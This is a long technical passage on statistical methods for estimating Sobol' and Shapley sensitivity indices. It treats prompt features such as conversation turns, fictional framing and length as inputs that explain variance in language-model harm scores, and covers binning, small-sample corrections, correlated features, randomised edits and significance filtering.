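
Counts of features such as earlier turns or sensitive terms have a few common values and a long tail of rare ones. Giving each value its own bin leaves many bins with only one or two records, so it makes sense to group some values.

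Equidistant bins are the easiest to set up, and Portone and colleagues chose them for the smaller of their neural networks. But a single outlier can make the bins too wide to separate the other values, even when there are many bins. If a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 1,000, fifty bins are each 20 wide, and even a few hundred would put 0, 1 and 2 in the same bin.

Choosing the number of bins without checking the feature's values can fail in the same way. *Simple binning algorithm and SimDec visualization for comprehensive sensitivity analysis* describes binning along the input's range, and its formula often gives only ten bins. If the longest conversation has 40 earlier turns, the first of ten equal-width bins pools all conversations with 0 to 3 earlier turns.

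Replacing the count x with log(1 + x) spreads out the low values. It doesn't change the true index, because each value keeps its own conditional mean. The four values above become 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 6.91, which fifty equidistant bins can separate.

A more direct solution gives each common value its own bin and groups only the tail:

1. Count the records for each value.
2. Give every value with at least m records its own bin.
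3. Merge the remaining values with their rare neighbours, in order, until each bin has at least m records.
4. Compute the index with the corrected variances.

The formula for partition bias shows how much a single tail bin lowers the index. Suppose the output variance is 5.66, as in the three-feature example, and the tail bin holds 10% of the prompts. If the conditional means inside the bin have a standard deviation of one point, the index falls by 0.1 × 1²/5.66 = 0.018. If the standard deviation is three points, the index falls by 0.16, and the tail needs more than one bin.

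If the threshold m is too high, it can merge values that should stay separate. In 100 records of X1, 70 prompts have no earlier turns, 20 have one and 10 have four. With m = 20, the ten prompts with four turns are too few for their own bin, so they have to join the prompts with one turn. The index drops to 0.264, the same error that the left-closed equiprobable bins produced. A threshold of 5 would have kept the values apart. With corrected variances, the main reason to raise the threshold is to reduce noise, but a noisy estimate is usually better than one that merges a rare, dangerous value with a harmless one.

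### Bins chosen from the outputs

All the partitions so far depend only on the feature. We can also use the outputs to choose the bins, by searching for the cuts that minimize the spread of outputs within each bin. Regression trees work this way, and with enough data the search would find the right bins for X1 automatically.

The search also finds patterns in noise. In the example of 50 useless templates with four prompts each, an analyst could sort the templates by average score and put the lower 25 in one bin and the upper 25 in the other. If scores are normally distributed, a template's average has half the standard deviation of a single score, and the two bin means fall about 0.4 of a single score's standard deviation below and above the overall mean. The estimated index is then about 0.16. Epsilon-squared lowers this estimate by less than 0.005 because it corrects for only two bins.

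Splitting the data solves this. The analyst chooses the bins on one half of the records and computes the index on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. A useless feature's index is again zero on average, but each half has fewer records for finding good bins.

Little published guidance exists on how best to choose such bins. Zhang and Chen note that an earlier scheme for selecting partitions minimised the estimator's variance without analysing its bias. Portone and colleagues leave partitions that balance the two errors to future work. Researchers rarely need to choose bins for most prompt features, because the features' values already supply sensible ones.

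### Shrinking the averages

Another response to small groups is to keep every value separate and pull its average towards the overall mean. Educational testing has long done this with test scores. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* gives Kelley's formula, which predicts a person's true score as

reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

For prompt templates, reliability is the share of variance in the template averages that comes from real differences between templates. A hierarchical model estimates it from the data. Templates with fewer prompts have lower reliability, so the model moves their estimates further towards the mean.

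In the example where templates explain 10% of the variance, the averages of four prompts have a variance of 0.325, of which 0.10 comes from real differences between templates, so the reliability is 0.31. If the overall mean score is 3 and one template averages 7, the shrunken estimate for that template is 3 + 0.31 × 4 = 4.2. Shrunken estimates are a sensible way to decide which templates to investigate first, because they keep the list from filling up with templates that scored high by chance on a few prompts.

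Taking the variance of the shrunken averages is a bad way to compute the index. Shrinking multiplies each deviation by 0.31, so the variance falls from 0.325, about three times the true value, to 0.31² × 0.325 = 0.031, about a third of it. The number to report is the model's estimate of the variance between templates, which should be close to 0.10.

A standard hierarchical model may not estimate the first-order index, because it treats the feature's values as draws from a population and, when every group is large, weights them equally. The first-order index weights them by frequency. For X1, the three conditional means are 2, 3 and 8, with an ordinary sample variance of 10.3 but a frequency-weighted variance of 3.16. The hierarchical model would therefore give 10.3/(10.3 + 2.5) = 0.81 instead of 0.558. An analyst can correct this by drawing many plausible sets of means from the fitted model,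 computing the frequency-weighted variance of each set, and averaging the results. The difference is small for templates that all have about the same number of prompts.

### Rank estimators and ties

Rank estimators do without bins. They build on a correlation coefficient by Sourav Chatterjee, which *Global Sensitivity Analysis* adapted to Sobol' indices. The calculation is short:

1. Sort the records by the feature.
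2. Multiply each output by the output of the next record. The last record pairs with the first.
3. Average the products and subtract the square of the mean output.
4. Divide by the variance of the outputs.

Two neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same feature value, so they can stand in for a pick-freeze pair without new model runs.

All of this assumes that sorting puts the records in a definite order. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* excludes ties when it introduces the coefficient, and its central limit theorem, which describes the random error in large samples, requires an output that changes smoothly with the feature's rank. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini, 2026) drops the smoothness requirement but still assumes a continuous feature, so that ties have probability zero. *Conditional Mean Independence,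 Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2026) pairs each record with its nearest neighbours, which also works for several features at once, but requires the distance between two random records to have a continuous distribution. X1 does not meet this requirement, because two random prompts have the same number of earlier turns, and therefore a distance of exactly zero, 54% of the time.

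Klein and Rochet (2023), in *Efficiency of the averaged rank-based estimator for first order Sobol index inference*, are the exception. They allow equal values in the sorted list. Their conditions concern only how the conditional mean and variance change with the feature and how widely the feature's values are spread.

The assumption matters less than it seems, provided the software breaks ties at random. Most neighbours then have exactly the same feature value, which is better than nearly the same. With K values in n records, only K of the n pairs straddle two different values, including the pair that joins the end of the list to the beginning. Chhaibi and colleagues show how much such pairs cost. Their theorem centres the estimate on

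S_i − Δ/(2·Var(Y))

where Δ is the average squared difference between the conditional means of neighbours. With 1,000 records of X1, three pairs straddle two values, and their squared differences are 1, 25 and 36. Δ is therefore 62/1,000, and the index falls by only 0.0055.

The theorem can also cover features with repeated values. Adding a random number to each value, too small to change the order of different values, makes the feature continuous without changing the conditional means. Sorting the altered values is the same as breaking ties at random. Chhaibi and colleagues need only a bounded output and a conditional mean that doesn't fluctuate too much, so their result then covers any feature with a fixed number of values when the harm score is between 0 and 10.

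Breaking ties by position in the file, however, can bias the rank estimator. In the earlier file that listed all the prompts without X2 first, sorting by X3 makes nearly all neighbours share X2 as well as X3. The estimator then gives X3 an index of about 0.442 instead of zero, the same false effect that appeared with equal groups. The nearest-neighbour version has a similar weakness, because a prompt with no earlier turns has hundreds of equally near neighbours and the software has to pick some of them.

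With random tie-breaking, the rank estimator is valid for discrete features, but it is not a good choice because it compares each record with only one other. Grouping by value, as ε² does, uses all the records that share a value. For a three-valued feature that has no effect, with 1,000 records, the standard deviation is about 0.032 for the rank estimate and about 0.002 for ε². With 20 such features, the rank estimator will probably give at least one of them an index above 0.04.

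Klein and Rochet reduce the noise by also multiplying each output by the second, third and later outputs after it, and averaging the results. They suggest using n^(1/3) lags, rounded down, which is ten for 1,000 records. The average reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples, and the theoretical reduction was up to 49% in one of their test models and 96% in another. For the useless feature above, ten lags reduce the standard deviation to 0.010. But longer lags pair more outputs that have different feature values, which for X1 lowers the average estimate from 0.558 to about 0.52.

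An analyst could take this idea to its limit by averaging the products of all pairs of records that share a value, and only those pairs. Algebraically, the result equals the estimate from one bin per value with corrected variances, apart from a factor of N/(N − 1). The rank estimator is therefore a noisier way to estimate what a groupby computes directly.

The estimator remains useful for features that seldom repeat, such as average word length, because the analyst doesn't have to choose bins. A long tail can still bias it. In one of Klein and Rochet's tests, the input has an exponential distribution and the conditional mean is x² − 3x. The bias stays high even for short lags and large samples, because the largest values are far apart and the conditional mean changes a lot between them. Prompt length could easily cause the same problem.

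### Which estimator for which feature

A prompt dataset usually contains several types of feature, and no single partition suits them all. Estimates from different partitions can still go into one ranking, as long as each has its small-sample bias removed.

| Feature | Suitable estimator | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no attribute, or a few common categories | One bin per value, with corrected variances | Repeated runs entered as separate records |
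| Many categories with few records each, such as templates | One bin per value with ε², or the between-group variance from a hierarchical model | A noisy estimate; equal weights in the hierarchical model |
| Categories that mostly occur once | Groups fixed before looking at the outputs | Differences hidden inside a group |
| Count with a long tail | Own bin for each common value, grouped tail | A rare value with a large effect merged with a common one |
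| Mostly zero, otherwise continuous | One bin for zero, ordinary bins for the rest | A wide top bin |
| Continuous score that seldom repeats | Ordinary bins, or a rank estimator averaged over lags | Large gaps between values in the tail |

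## Total effects and correlated features in existing data

A yes/no feature splits a dataset into two groups, and both are usually large enough for a good estimate of S_i. T_i is much harder to estimate. It is the variance that remains when every other feature is known, so the analyst needs groups of records that agree on all the other features. If each feature has four values, the other features have 4^5 = 1,024 combinations in a dataset with six features and 4^9 = 262,144 in a dataset with ten.

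Suppose a team has 5,000 records, spread evenly over the combinations of feature values. With six features, about five records share each combination of the five features other than the one being studied. With ten features, only about 48 pairs of records agree on the other nine, and 98% of the records match no other record on those nine.

| Method | Idea | How the error shrinks | Unordered categories |
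|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | Compare records that agree on all other features | Like 1/√N, once most combinations have several records | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | Compare records that nearly agree | More slowly with each added feature | Yes, but someone must define a distance |
| Signed kernels | Weight pairs by closeness, with some negative weights | Like 1/√N, if the output is smooth enough | No |
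| Surrogate model | Fit a model to the records and analyse that | Depends on the model | Yes |
| New experiment | Run prompts that differ in one feature | Like 1/√N for any number of features | Yes |

### Exact matches

T_i equals 1 minus the share of variance that all the other features explain together. The analyst can treat each combination of the other features as one value of a single categorical variable, compute ε² for that variable as in the previous section, and estimate T_i as 1 − ε². For X3 in the three-feature example, X1 and X2 have only six combinations, so a few hundred records are plenty. The method doesn't require smooth effects or independent features.

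The correction for small groups matters far more for T_i than for S_i. If the other nine features explain nothing, T_i should be 1. With 5,000 records in about 4,950 groups, the plug-in estimate is about 0.01, because it treats every record without a match as fully explained. The corrected estimate averages 1, but it relies on only those 48 pairs to estimate the variance within groups.

Real prompts are not spread evenly, so common combinations will supply more matches than this. Most matches then come from ordinary prompts. An unusual combination of features that produces very harmful answers may occur only once, so it would contribute nothing to the variance within groups.

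### Nearest neighbours

Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, relax the matching. Their estimator has three steps:

1. For each record, find the three closest records on all features except X_i. The record itself usually counts as one of them.
2. Compute the sample variance of the three outputs.
3. Average these variances over the records and divide by the variance of all the outputs.

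The estimate provably converges to the true T_i when the output is bounded, as a score from 0 to 10 is. The features can be continuous or categorical, ordered or not, provided the software picks at random among equally close records.

The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. For continuous features and a smooth output, Broto and colleagues show that the error shrinks at least about as fast as N^(−1/(2(p − 1))), where p is the number of features. With ten features the exponent is −1/18, so halving this bound takes 2^18 = 262,144 times as many records. Chatterjee and colleagues prove a faster rate for their nearest-neighbour estimator, under different conditions. With nine matching features, that rate is about N^(−1/9), so halving the bound still takes 512 times as many records.

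Huang and Joseph (2024) wrongly state, in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, that the rate in Broto and colleagues' theorem is close to 1/√N for any number of features. The theorem gives that rate only when the neighbours have to match on a single feature, as they do for S_i.

These rates are guaranteed for a wide class of functions, but estimates from a particular dataset can be much more accurate. Broto and colleagues tested their method on the sum of ten correlated normal inputs, using 10,000 records to estimate Shapley effects (explained below), which average over many groups of features. The typical error was 0.027, compared with 0.024 when they could draw new inputs from the known distribution. This was a mild test, though, because a sum has no interactions or sudden jumps.

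The rates for continuous features don't apply to features with only a few values. Once the dataset is large enough, every record has exact matches and the method becomes the same as the previous one. Until then, some neighbours also differ on another feature, and that feature's effect is counted in the estimate of T_i. In the three-feature example, the true T of X3 is 0.044, but the estimate rises to 0.124 if a tenth of the neighbours also differ on X2.

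Which mismatches occur depends on how the analyst measures distance. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) uses software that turns each category into several yes/no variables and rescales them so that ordinary distances make sense. But there is no natural scale for comparing a change of persona with two extra turns of conversation. It seems safer to require exact matches on the features with large first-order indices and allow mismatches only on the others.

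Irrelevant features make matching harder, so Huang and Joseph select features before estimating T_i. Their program adds features one at a time, choosing the one that most increases the explained variance, and stops when no feature increases it. It then repeatedly removes features whose estimated T_i is zero. In one test, only five features mattered and the program had 1,000 noisy records. Even with 1,000 candidate features, it picked exactly those five in at least 99% of trials when the features were independent or moderately correlated, and in 58% when neighbouring features had a correlation parameter of 0.9.

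The forward search could miss safety-relevant effects that depend on two features in combination. Adding either feature alone explains nothing, so the program may stop before it tries them together. It would find X3 in the three-feature example because it would already have added X2.

### Signed kernels

A kernel estimator uses many pairs of records and gives closer pairs more weight. If all the weights are positive, the small mismatches within pairs add up and bias the estimate. *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels* (da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues, 2023) allows negative weights, chosen so that most of this bias cancels.

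A simpler calculation shows why negative weights help. Suppose an estimate from pairs at distance h has an error proportional to h². Halving the distance divides the error by four, so taking 4/3 of the estimate from the closer pairs and subtracting 1/3 of the other estimate removes the error.

With this approach, the error shrinks like 1/√N for groups of any size, provided the output is smooth enough. For T_i with ten features, the output must have more than 9/2 derivatives, so roughly five. The proof also requires independent features with continuous distributions, whose densities the analyst must know or estimate very accurately.

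Yes/no attributes, personas and counts all violate these conditions. A prompt either has a fictional framing or doesn't, so distances on that feature can't shrink gradually, as they must for the error to cancel. This rules out the method for most prompt datasets, however good its convergence rate.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a statistical model, fitted to the records, that predicts the output from the features. Evaluating it takes almost no compute, so an analyst can run a pick-freeze design on the surrogate instead of the language model. The resulting indices describe the surrogate, and they are right for the language model only if the surrogate reproduces its effects and interactions correctly.

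A surrogate regression without interaction terms, fitted to the three-feature example, gives X3 a coefficient of zero and so wrongly estimates its T as zero. In any additive model with independent features, T_i equals S_i for every feature, whatever the records contain. Random forests and other flexible models can learn interactions and handle categories well, but Huang and Joseph point out that several models may fit the data almost equally well and still rank the features differently. A pick-freeze design can also require the surrogate to predict outcomes for feature combinations that never occur in the data.

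The analyst can avoid those impossible combinations by fitting two models, one with all the features and one without X_i, and comparing their R² (the share of variance each explains) on new records. Huang and Joseph prove that, for an output without noise, leaving out X_i lowers the best achievable R² by exactly T_i. In their comparison on ten correlated features, a random-forest version of this method gave good estimates for several features but had difficulty identifying the irrelevant ones. They mostly ran the competing methods at default settings, so a better-tuned model might have done better.

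### New runs

A fully crossed experiment runs every combination of feature values. Six features with four values each require 4,096 prompts, and ten require 1,048,576. As with any complete design, the analyst should leave out the small-sample correction.

A pick-freeze design is more practical with many features. It needs N(d + 2) runs to estimate all the indices of d features, but its error shrinks like 1/√N regardless of the number of features. According to da Veiga and colleagues, its central limit theorem requires only that the output has a finite fourth moment, which any bounded score has. The design also works with categorical features, since the analyst can just draw another category.

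*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2022) tested eight pick-freeze formulas for T_i on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's formula, which is half the average squared change in the output when X_i is redrawn, was among the best both at estimating the values of T_i and at ranking the inputs. Homma and Saltelli's original formula was among those that did considerably worse. All the inputs were continuous and independent.

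If a team cares about only one or two features and can still run the same model version, it can use its stored prompts as half of the design. For each feature, it edits that feature in 1,000 stored prompts, runs the 1,000 edited versions and compares the new scores with the stored ones.

### Why an irrelevant feature doesn't score zero

So far the output has been a fixed function of the features. Now let f be the average output for prompts with given features, and let σ² be the average variance among outputs with the same recorded features. The law of total variance gives

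E[Var(Y | all but X_i)] = E[Var(f | all but X_i)] + σ²

The last term is the same for every feature. Knowing all the others can't remove the noise, so every total-effect index includes it.

Suppose the scores in the three-feature example also vary with a variance of 1 when the team reruns a prompt. The total variance rises from 5.66 to 6.66. The table adds a fourth feature, X4, that does nothing:

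| Feature | T without noise | T with noise | T after averaging 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.558 | 0.625 | 0.566 |
| X2 | 0.442 | 0.526 | 0.451 |
| X3 | 0.044 | 0.188 | 0.061 |
| X4 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.017 |

X4 has a T of 0.150, well above the level at which people would call a feature irrelevant. When harms are rare, a feature with no effect can have a much higher T. In the earlier example where the model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a feature with no effect has a T of 0.977, and the only feature that matters has a T of 1. The features are still ranked correctly, but their T values differ by only 0.023.

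Averaging R runs of each prompt divides the sampling-noise variance by R, and the team can estimate and subtract the remainder. To do this, it computes the variance of the R outputs for each prompt, averages these variances over the prompts, divides by R, and subtracts the result from both the numerator of T_i and the variance of Y. This works even if the noise differs from prompt to prompt, as it does for yes/no labels, because the formula uses only the average noise variance.

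Repeated runs do not remove the effect of unrecorded wording, which is also part of σ². Huang and Joseph's method can remove both kinds of variation. It computes the variance among neighbours that match on everything except X_i, which we can call A_i, and the variance among neighbours that match on everything including X_i, called B. The estimate is

T̂_i = (A_i − B) / (Var(Y) − B)

In a test on the Ishigami function with added noise and 10,000 records, the uncorrected nearest-neighbour estimator was too high for all three inputs, while the corrected one was accurate. The recommended number of neighbours is two for numerical outputs and three for yes/no outputs. The drawback is that B needs matches on one more feature than A_i, and in a dataset with ten features such matches may be very rare.

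### When features are correlated

The features in a real prompt log are rarely independent. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer exactly when the prompt is written as fiction. X1 is 1 for prompts written as fiction, and X2 is 1 for long prompts. Half of the prompts are fiction, half are long, and the two features have the same value in 90% of prompts. The output is Y = X1, so length has no effect.

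The variance of Y is 0.25. Knowing X1 determines Y, so S1 = 1. Among long prompts the average output is 0.9, and among short ones it is 0.1. Both are 0.4 from the overall average of 0.5, so

S2 = 0.4² / 0.25 = 0.64

For the total effects, knowing X2 leaves a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and knowing X1 leaves none:

T1 = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

T2 = 0 / 0.25 = 0

Prompt length appears to explain 64% of the variance in harm, although it has no effect on the model's output. The first-order indices sum to 1.64, and both total-effect indices are smaller than the corresponding first-order ones. With independent features, the first-order indices could sum to at most 1, and each total-effect index T_i would equal the first-order index S_i plus the interactions, so it could not be smaller. When features are correlated, the terms of the decomposition can also be correlated, so their variances no longer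 add up to the total variance.

Both indices still measure how much an input helps predict the output. S_i is the drop in prediction error from learning X_i before any other input, and T_i is the drop from learning it after all the others. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) interprets T_i this way for dependent inputs. A small T_i means the other inputs predict the output almost as well without X_i. The same paper warns that an input can have a large Sobol' index only because it is strongly correlated with an influential one, as prompt length does here with S2.

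When features are correlated, an influential feature can have a small T_i. If fiction and length agreed 99% of the time, T1 would fall to 0.04, although X1 would still determine every answer. If they always agreed, both total-effect indices would be zero, and an analyst who dropped both features for that reason would lose all the information about harm. Analysts should therefore drop features one at a time and recompute the indices after each removal.

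Huang and Joseph give a similar example in which Y = X1 + X2 and a third, useless input has a correlation of 0.9 with X2. Including the useless input in the dataset lowers T2 from 0.5 to 0.095. They conclude that analysts should remove irrelevant features before measuring importance. This advice is reasonable, but a stronger correlation makes it both more important and harder to follow.

Correlation can also be mistaken for interaction. If the same two features instead give Y = X1 − X2, length reduces the score as much as fiction raises it. The two effects usually cancel, and both features have an S of 0.10 and a T of 0.90. If the features were independent, such a wide gap between S and T would mean that interactions dominate, but this function has no interactions.

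If total-effect indices sum to less than 1, the features are dependent, unless the shortfall comes from estimation error. Huang and Joseph estimated these indices for eight measurements used to predict the age of abalones, a kind of sea snail. The indices sum to only 0.23 because length, diameter and the weights largely duplicate one another. Prompt features such as the number of words, characters and sentences would probably behave the same way. An analyst can combine such features into one group and compute an index for the group, without having to decide which of the three measures of length is responsible.

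### Shapley effects

Shapley effects give each feature a single share of the variance, even when the features are correlated. The statistician Art Owen introduced them to sensitivity analysis, borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The analyst adds the features one at a time, records how much each one increases the explained variance, and averages each feature's increases over every possible order.

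With two features there are two orders:

| Order | Share added by X1 | Share added by X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 1 | 0 |
| X2, then X1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.32 |

For p features, let V_u be the variance that a group u explains, Var(E[Y | X_u]). The formula is

Sh_i = 1/(p·Var(Y)) × Σ (V_(u with i) − V_u) / C(p − 1, |u|)

where the sum covers every group u that does not contain X_i, |u| is the number of features in it, and C counts the groups of that size. With independent features, this splits each interaction equally among its members. In the three-feature example, the interaction share of 0.044 goes half to X2 and half to X3, which gives 0.558, 0.420 and 0.022.

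Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1, so no variance is counted twice. Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, considers their rankings sensible when inputs are dependent, but notes that each share mixes a feature's interactions with its correlations. A share of 0.32 could belong to a feature with a modest effect of its own or, as here, to one with no effect.

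Foucault and colleagues call this second case "Shapley's joke". The shares depend on which features the team records, so the problem gets worse when a dataset contains several versions of the same useless feature. If the team records prompt length twice, as words and as characters, and both give the same yes/no value, each copy gets 0.21 of the variance. Together they get 0.43, compared with 0.32 for a single copy, and the share of X1 falls from 0.68 to 0.57.

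Proportional marginal effects, an alternative that Foucault and colleagues compare with Shapley effects, divide the variance in proportion to what each feature adds when the others are known. For two features, the shares are proportional to T1 and T2, so X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 0. The choice of rule can change the conclusion. In a model of the French COVID-19 epidemic, the probability that an infected person has mild or no symptoms received 32% of the variance in reported cases under the Shapley rule and 88% under the proportional one. Both sets of shares sum to 1, and the data can't determine which division is right.

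Neither rule makes estimation easier. Ten features form 1,022 groups, not counting the empty group and the full set, and estimates for the larger groups face the same shortage of matching records as estimates of T_i. Foucault and colleagues estimated the shares for a model of radiation doses from 8,848 CT examinations. For head scans, their estimate of the patient's gender's share of the variance in brain dose was −0.2%, although an exact Shapley effect cannot be negative. They attribute negative shares to errors in the nearest-neighbour method.

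The shares should sum to the fraction of the variance that the features explain. Some programs force them to sum to 1, which is correct when the features determine the output. If the output is noisy, however, these programs assign all the noise to whichever feature comes last in an order, so averaging over the orders divides the noise equally among the features. In the example of rare harms, each of ten features would get almost 0.1 from noise alone.

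### From attribution to the effect of an edit

A safety team is likely to ask next what would happen if users wrote their prompts differently, and none of these indices directly shows that when computed from a prompt log. In the example with fiction and length, long prompts get harmful answers 90% of the time and short ones 10%, but shortening every prompt while keeping its fictional framing would prevent no harmful answers.

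The total-effect index solves the problem in that example, where T2 is zero, only because the team recorded X1, whether the request was fictional. Without X1, no analysis of the log could distinguish the effect of length from that of fiction. Length would still have an S of 0.64, and once the noise was removed it would appear to be the only cause of harm. Logs always leave something out, such as the user's purpose or the details of the wording, and people who write long prompts may differ from others in those respects.

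T_i depends on how much X_i varies among prompts whose other features agree, so it does not measure the size of an edit's effect, even when every cause is recorded. Fictional requests are mostly long, so X1 seldom changes among long prompts, and T1 is 0.36. If an experimenter instead switched X1 at random, regardless of length, half the average squared change in Y would be 0.25, and dividing by the variance of Y gives 1.

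Random assignment solves this problem. If the experimenter draws each feature at random, independently of the other features and of the request, users' habits can't create a correlation between them. The difference between two conditional means then estimates the average effect of changing the feature, and S_i measures the share of the variance that those average effects produce. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues drew personas at random, so the differences in refusal rates between their personas can be read as causal effects, which would not be true in a log where users chose their own personas.

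A team can learn about one feature by randomising only that feature, even if the others remain correlated. Running both versions of the same request makes the comparison more precise, because the unrecorded wording is the same in both and their scores differ only through the feature and sampling noise. The squared differences, averaged over repeated runs, give T_i, which also detects effects that cancel in the average, as those of X3 do.

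The edit must change only what the team intends to change. Placing a request inside a story usually makes it longer and adds characters, and it may alter what the user is asking for. A randomised comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. To separate the effect of the story from the effect of length, the team would need a control version padded with neutral text to the same length.

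Discarding prompts after the randomisation can make the features correlated again. For example, if the team deletes every combination that reads unnaturally, and most of the deleted prompts are short stories, fiction and length will be correlated among the prompts that remain. It is better to exclude unsuitable requests before assigning any features, using a rule that doesn't depend on which features they will receive.

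## Telling a real ranking from sampling noise

Sorting estimated indices always produces a ranking, even when none of the features matters. Portone and colleagues use a test function to show how misleading such a ranking can be. The function has 1,000 independent inputs, most of which have almost no effect. The true first-order indices sum to 0.35, and interactions account for the rest of the variance. With 1,000 records, the positive estimates sum to 4.37, although the true indices cannot sum to more than 1.

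With 50 bins and the small-sample correction, the estimate for a useless input averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Roughly half of these estimates are positive, and the positive ones together add about 4 to the sum. The largest of 1,000 such estimates is typically about 0.036. This function's two largest true indices are about 0.061 and 0.015, so the second most important input would usually rank below dozens of inputs that do almost nothing.

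### Two rates of error

More data helps because the noise in useless inputs shrinks fastest. Portone and colleagues prove that, with fixed bins, the error shrinks like 1/N when the true index is zero and like 1/√N when the binned index is above zero. The reason is that the index adds up squared differences between bin averages and the overall average. If the true difference for a bin is d and chance adds an error e, the square is

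(d + e)² = d² + 2de + e²

The error e shrinks like 1/√N. For a useless input, d is zero, so only e² remains, and it shrinks like 1/N. For an important input, the largest error term is 2de, which shrinks like 1/√N. Collecting 100 times as many records therefore reduces the noise for useless inputs by a factor of 100, but reduces the error for important inputs by a factor of only 10.

### A filter based on negative estimates

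A true index can't be negative, so negative estimates show how large the noise is. Portone and colleagues use them to set a threshold:

1. Take all the negative estimates.
2. Add a mirror image of each one on the positive side of zero.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the combined set.
4. Drop every input whose estimate is below four of these standard deviations.

Using only the negative estimates keeps the important inputs from inflating the threshold. Portone and colleagues chose four standard deviations instead of three because the noise has a longer tail on the positive side. Mirroring also requires the noise to be centred on zero, which it is once one corrects the sign error in their appendix.

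To check the threshold, they estimated the index of a dummy input, which has no effect, in 1,000 fresh datasets. The mirrored standard deviation was close to the true one but slightly too small at every sample size. The table gives the sum of the indices that remain after filtering, for different thresholds:

| Records | All positive estimates | 3 standard deviations | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
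| 1,000 | 4.37 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

With 1,000 records, the answer depends mostly on the choice of threshold. Much of the 0.18 sum probably comes from inputs whose estimates were high by chance, because only the largest true index exceeds four standard deviations, or about 0.04. This would explain why the sum falls to 0.15 with 10,000 records. With 100,000 records, the filter recovers most of the true 0.35, and the exact threshold matters little.

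### Results for two neural networks

Portone and colleagues designed the filter for their analog chips, so the inputs in these applications are hardware weights, not prompt features.

The first network detects bright spots in satellite images, and the output is its average predicted brightness over 5,000 test images. With 50,000 random versions of the network, the filter kept 209 of 10,696 weights, whose indices sum to 0.96. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the sum is 1.14, above the maximum of 1 for independent inputs, so some noise remains. The ten largest indices sum to 0.52, and eight of them belong to weights in the first layer.

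The second network sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten categories such as cats and trucks. The output is the share of 1,000 test images that it classifies correctly. Random errors in the weights reduce this share from 88.9% to about 68% on average. With 750,000 versions, the filter kept 1,205 of 174,128 weights, with indices that sum to 0.28. One layer contains 768 of these weights and accounts for 0.24 of the sum.

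Some of the 1,205 are probably false positives. With 50 bins, about one in a thousand inputs with no effect passes the filter by chance. If nearly all the weights had no effect, about 170 would pass this way, and their indices would add only about 0.01 to the sum. Including them would do little harm when engineers decide which weights to program more precisely.

### Why the filter does not suit prompt features

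A team with a dozen prompt features has too few negative estimates to set a reliable threshold. If eight features are useless, typically four or five of them will have negative estimates, and a standard deviation based on so few numbers can easily be wrong by a third. If all twelve features matter, there may be no negative estimates, and then the team can't calculate a threshold.

Some prompt features also have noisier estimates than others. For a feature that has no effect, the standard deviation of the estimate is seven times as large when the feature has 50 equally common values, such as prompt templates, as when it has two, so no single threshold suits both.

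Restricting the filter to yes/no features doesn't solve the problem. The estimate for a useless yes/no feature can hardly fall below −1/N, but it can rise to several times 1/N. The mirrored negatives therefore understate the noise, and about 4% of useless features pass.

Rare harms make the noise even more skewed. Portone and colleagues simulated outputs with a skewness of 6.3, 20 and 63 (a symmetric distribution has zero skewness). The noise in a useless index became only mildly skewed at about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records respectively. A yes/no harm label with the same skewness would have about 25 harmful answers in each dataset. The number of harmful answers is therefore a better guide to how skewed the noise is than the number of records.

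Suppose 1,000 records contain only five harmful answers, and a useless feature has 50 bins of 20 records each. In 82% of cases, the five answers fall in five different bins and the estimated index is −0.004. If two share a bin, the estimate is 0.017. Mirroring the negative estimates around zero gives a threshold of 0.016, so almost a fifth of useless features pass a filter that seems very strict.

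### Permutation tests and dummy features

A permutation test measures the noise separately for each feature:

1. Compute the feature's index.
2. Shuffle the feature's values among the records, leaving the outputs in place, and compute the index again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Count the shuffled indices that are at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by 1,000.

The result is a p-value, the probability of an index at least this large if the feature had nothing to do with the output. Shuffling preserves the number of feature values, how common each one is, and how skewed the outputs are. In the example with five harmful answers, an index of 0.017 has a p-value of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance.

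Prompts built from the same request form a family. If a feature has the same value throughout each family, the analyst should shuffle its values between whole families of similar size. If it varies within families, the analyst should shuffle its values only within each family.

Strictly, the permutation test's null hypothesis is that the feature and the output are completely unrelated, but S_i depends only on the averages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts have a feature that leaves the average harm score unchanged but raises its variance from 1 to 4. A permutation test at the 5% level would then report an effect about a quarter of the time. Dividing the difference in averages by its standard error before each comparison largely fixes this. The problem doesn't arise when the output is a yes/no label, because equal averages then imply equal variances. Chatterjee and colleagues offer a test of the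 averages that needs no resampling. In their simulations, it kept to its stated error rate in cases where more general tests reported too many effects. But their theory doesn't cover features with repeated values.

If twelve independent features have no effect, testing each at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false finding. Holm's procedure corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

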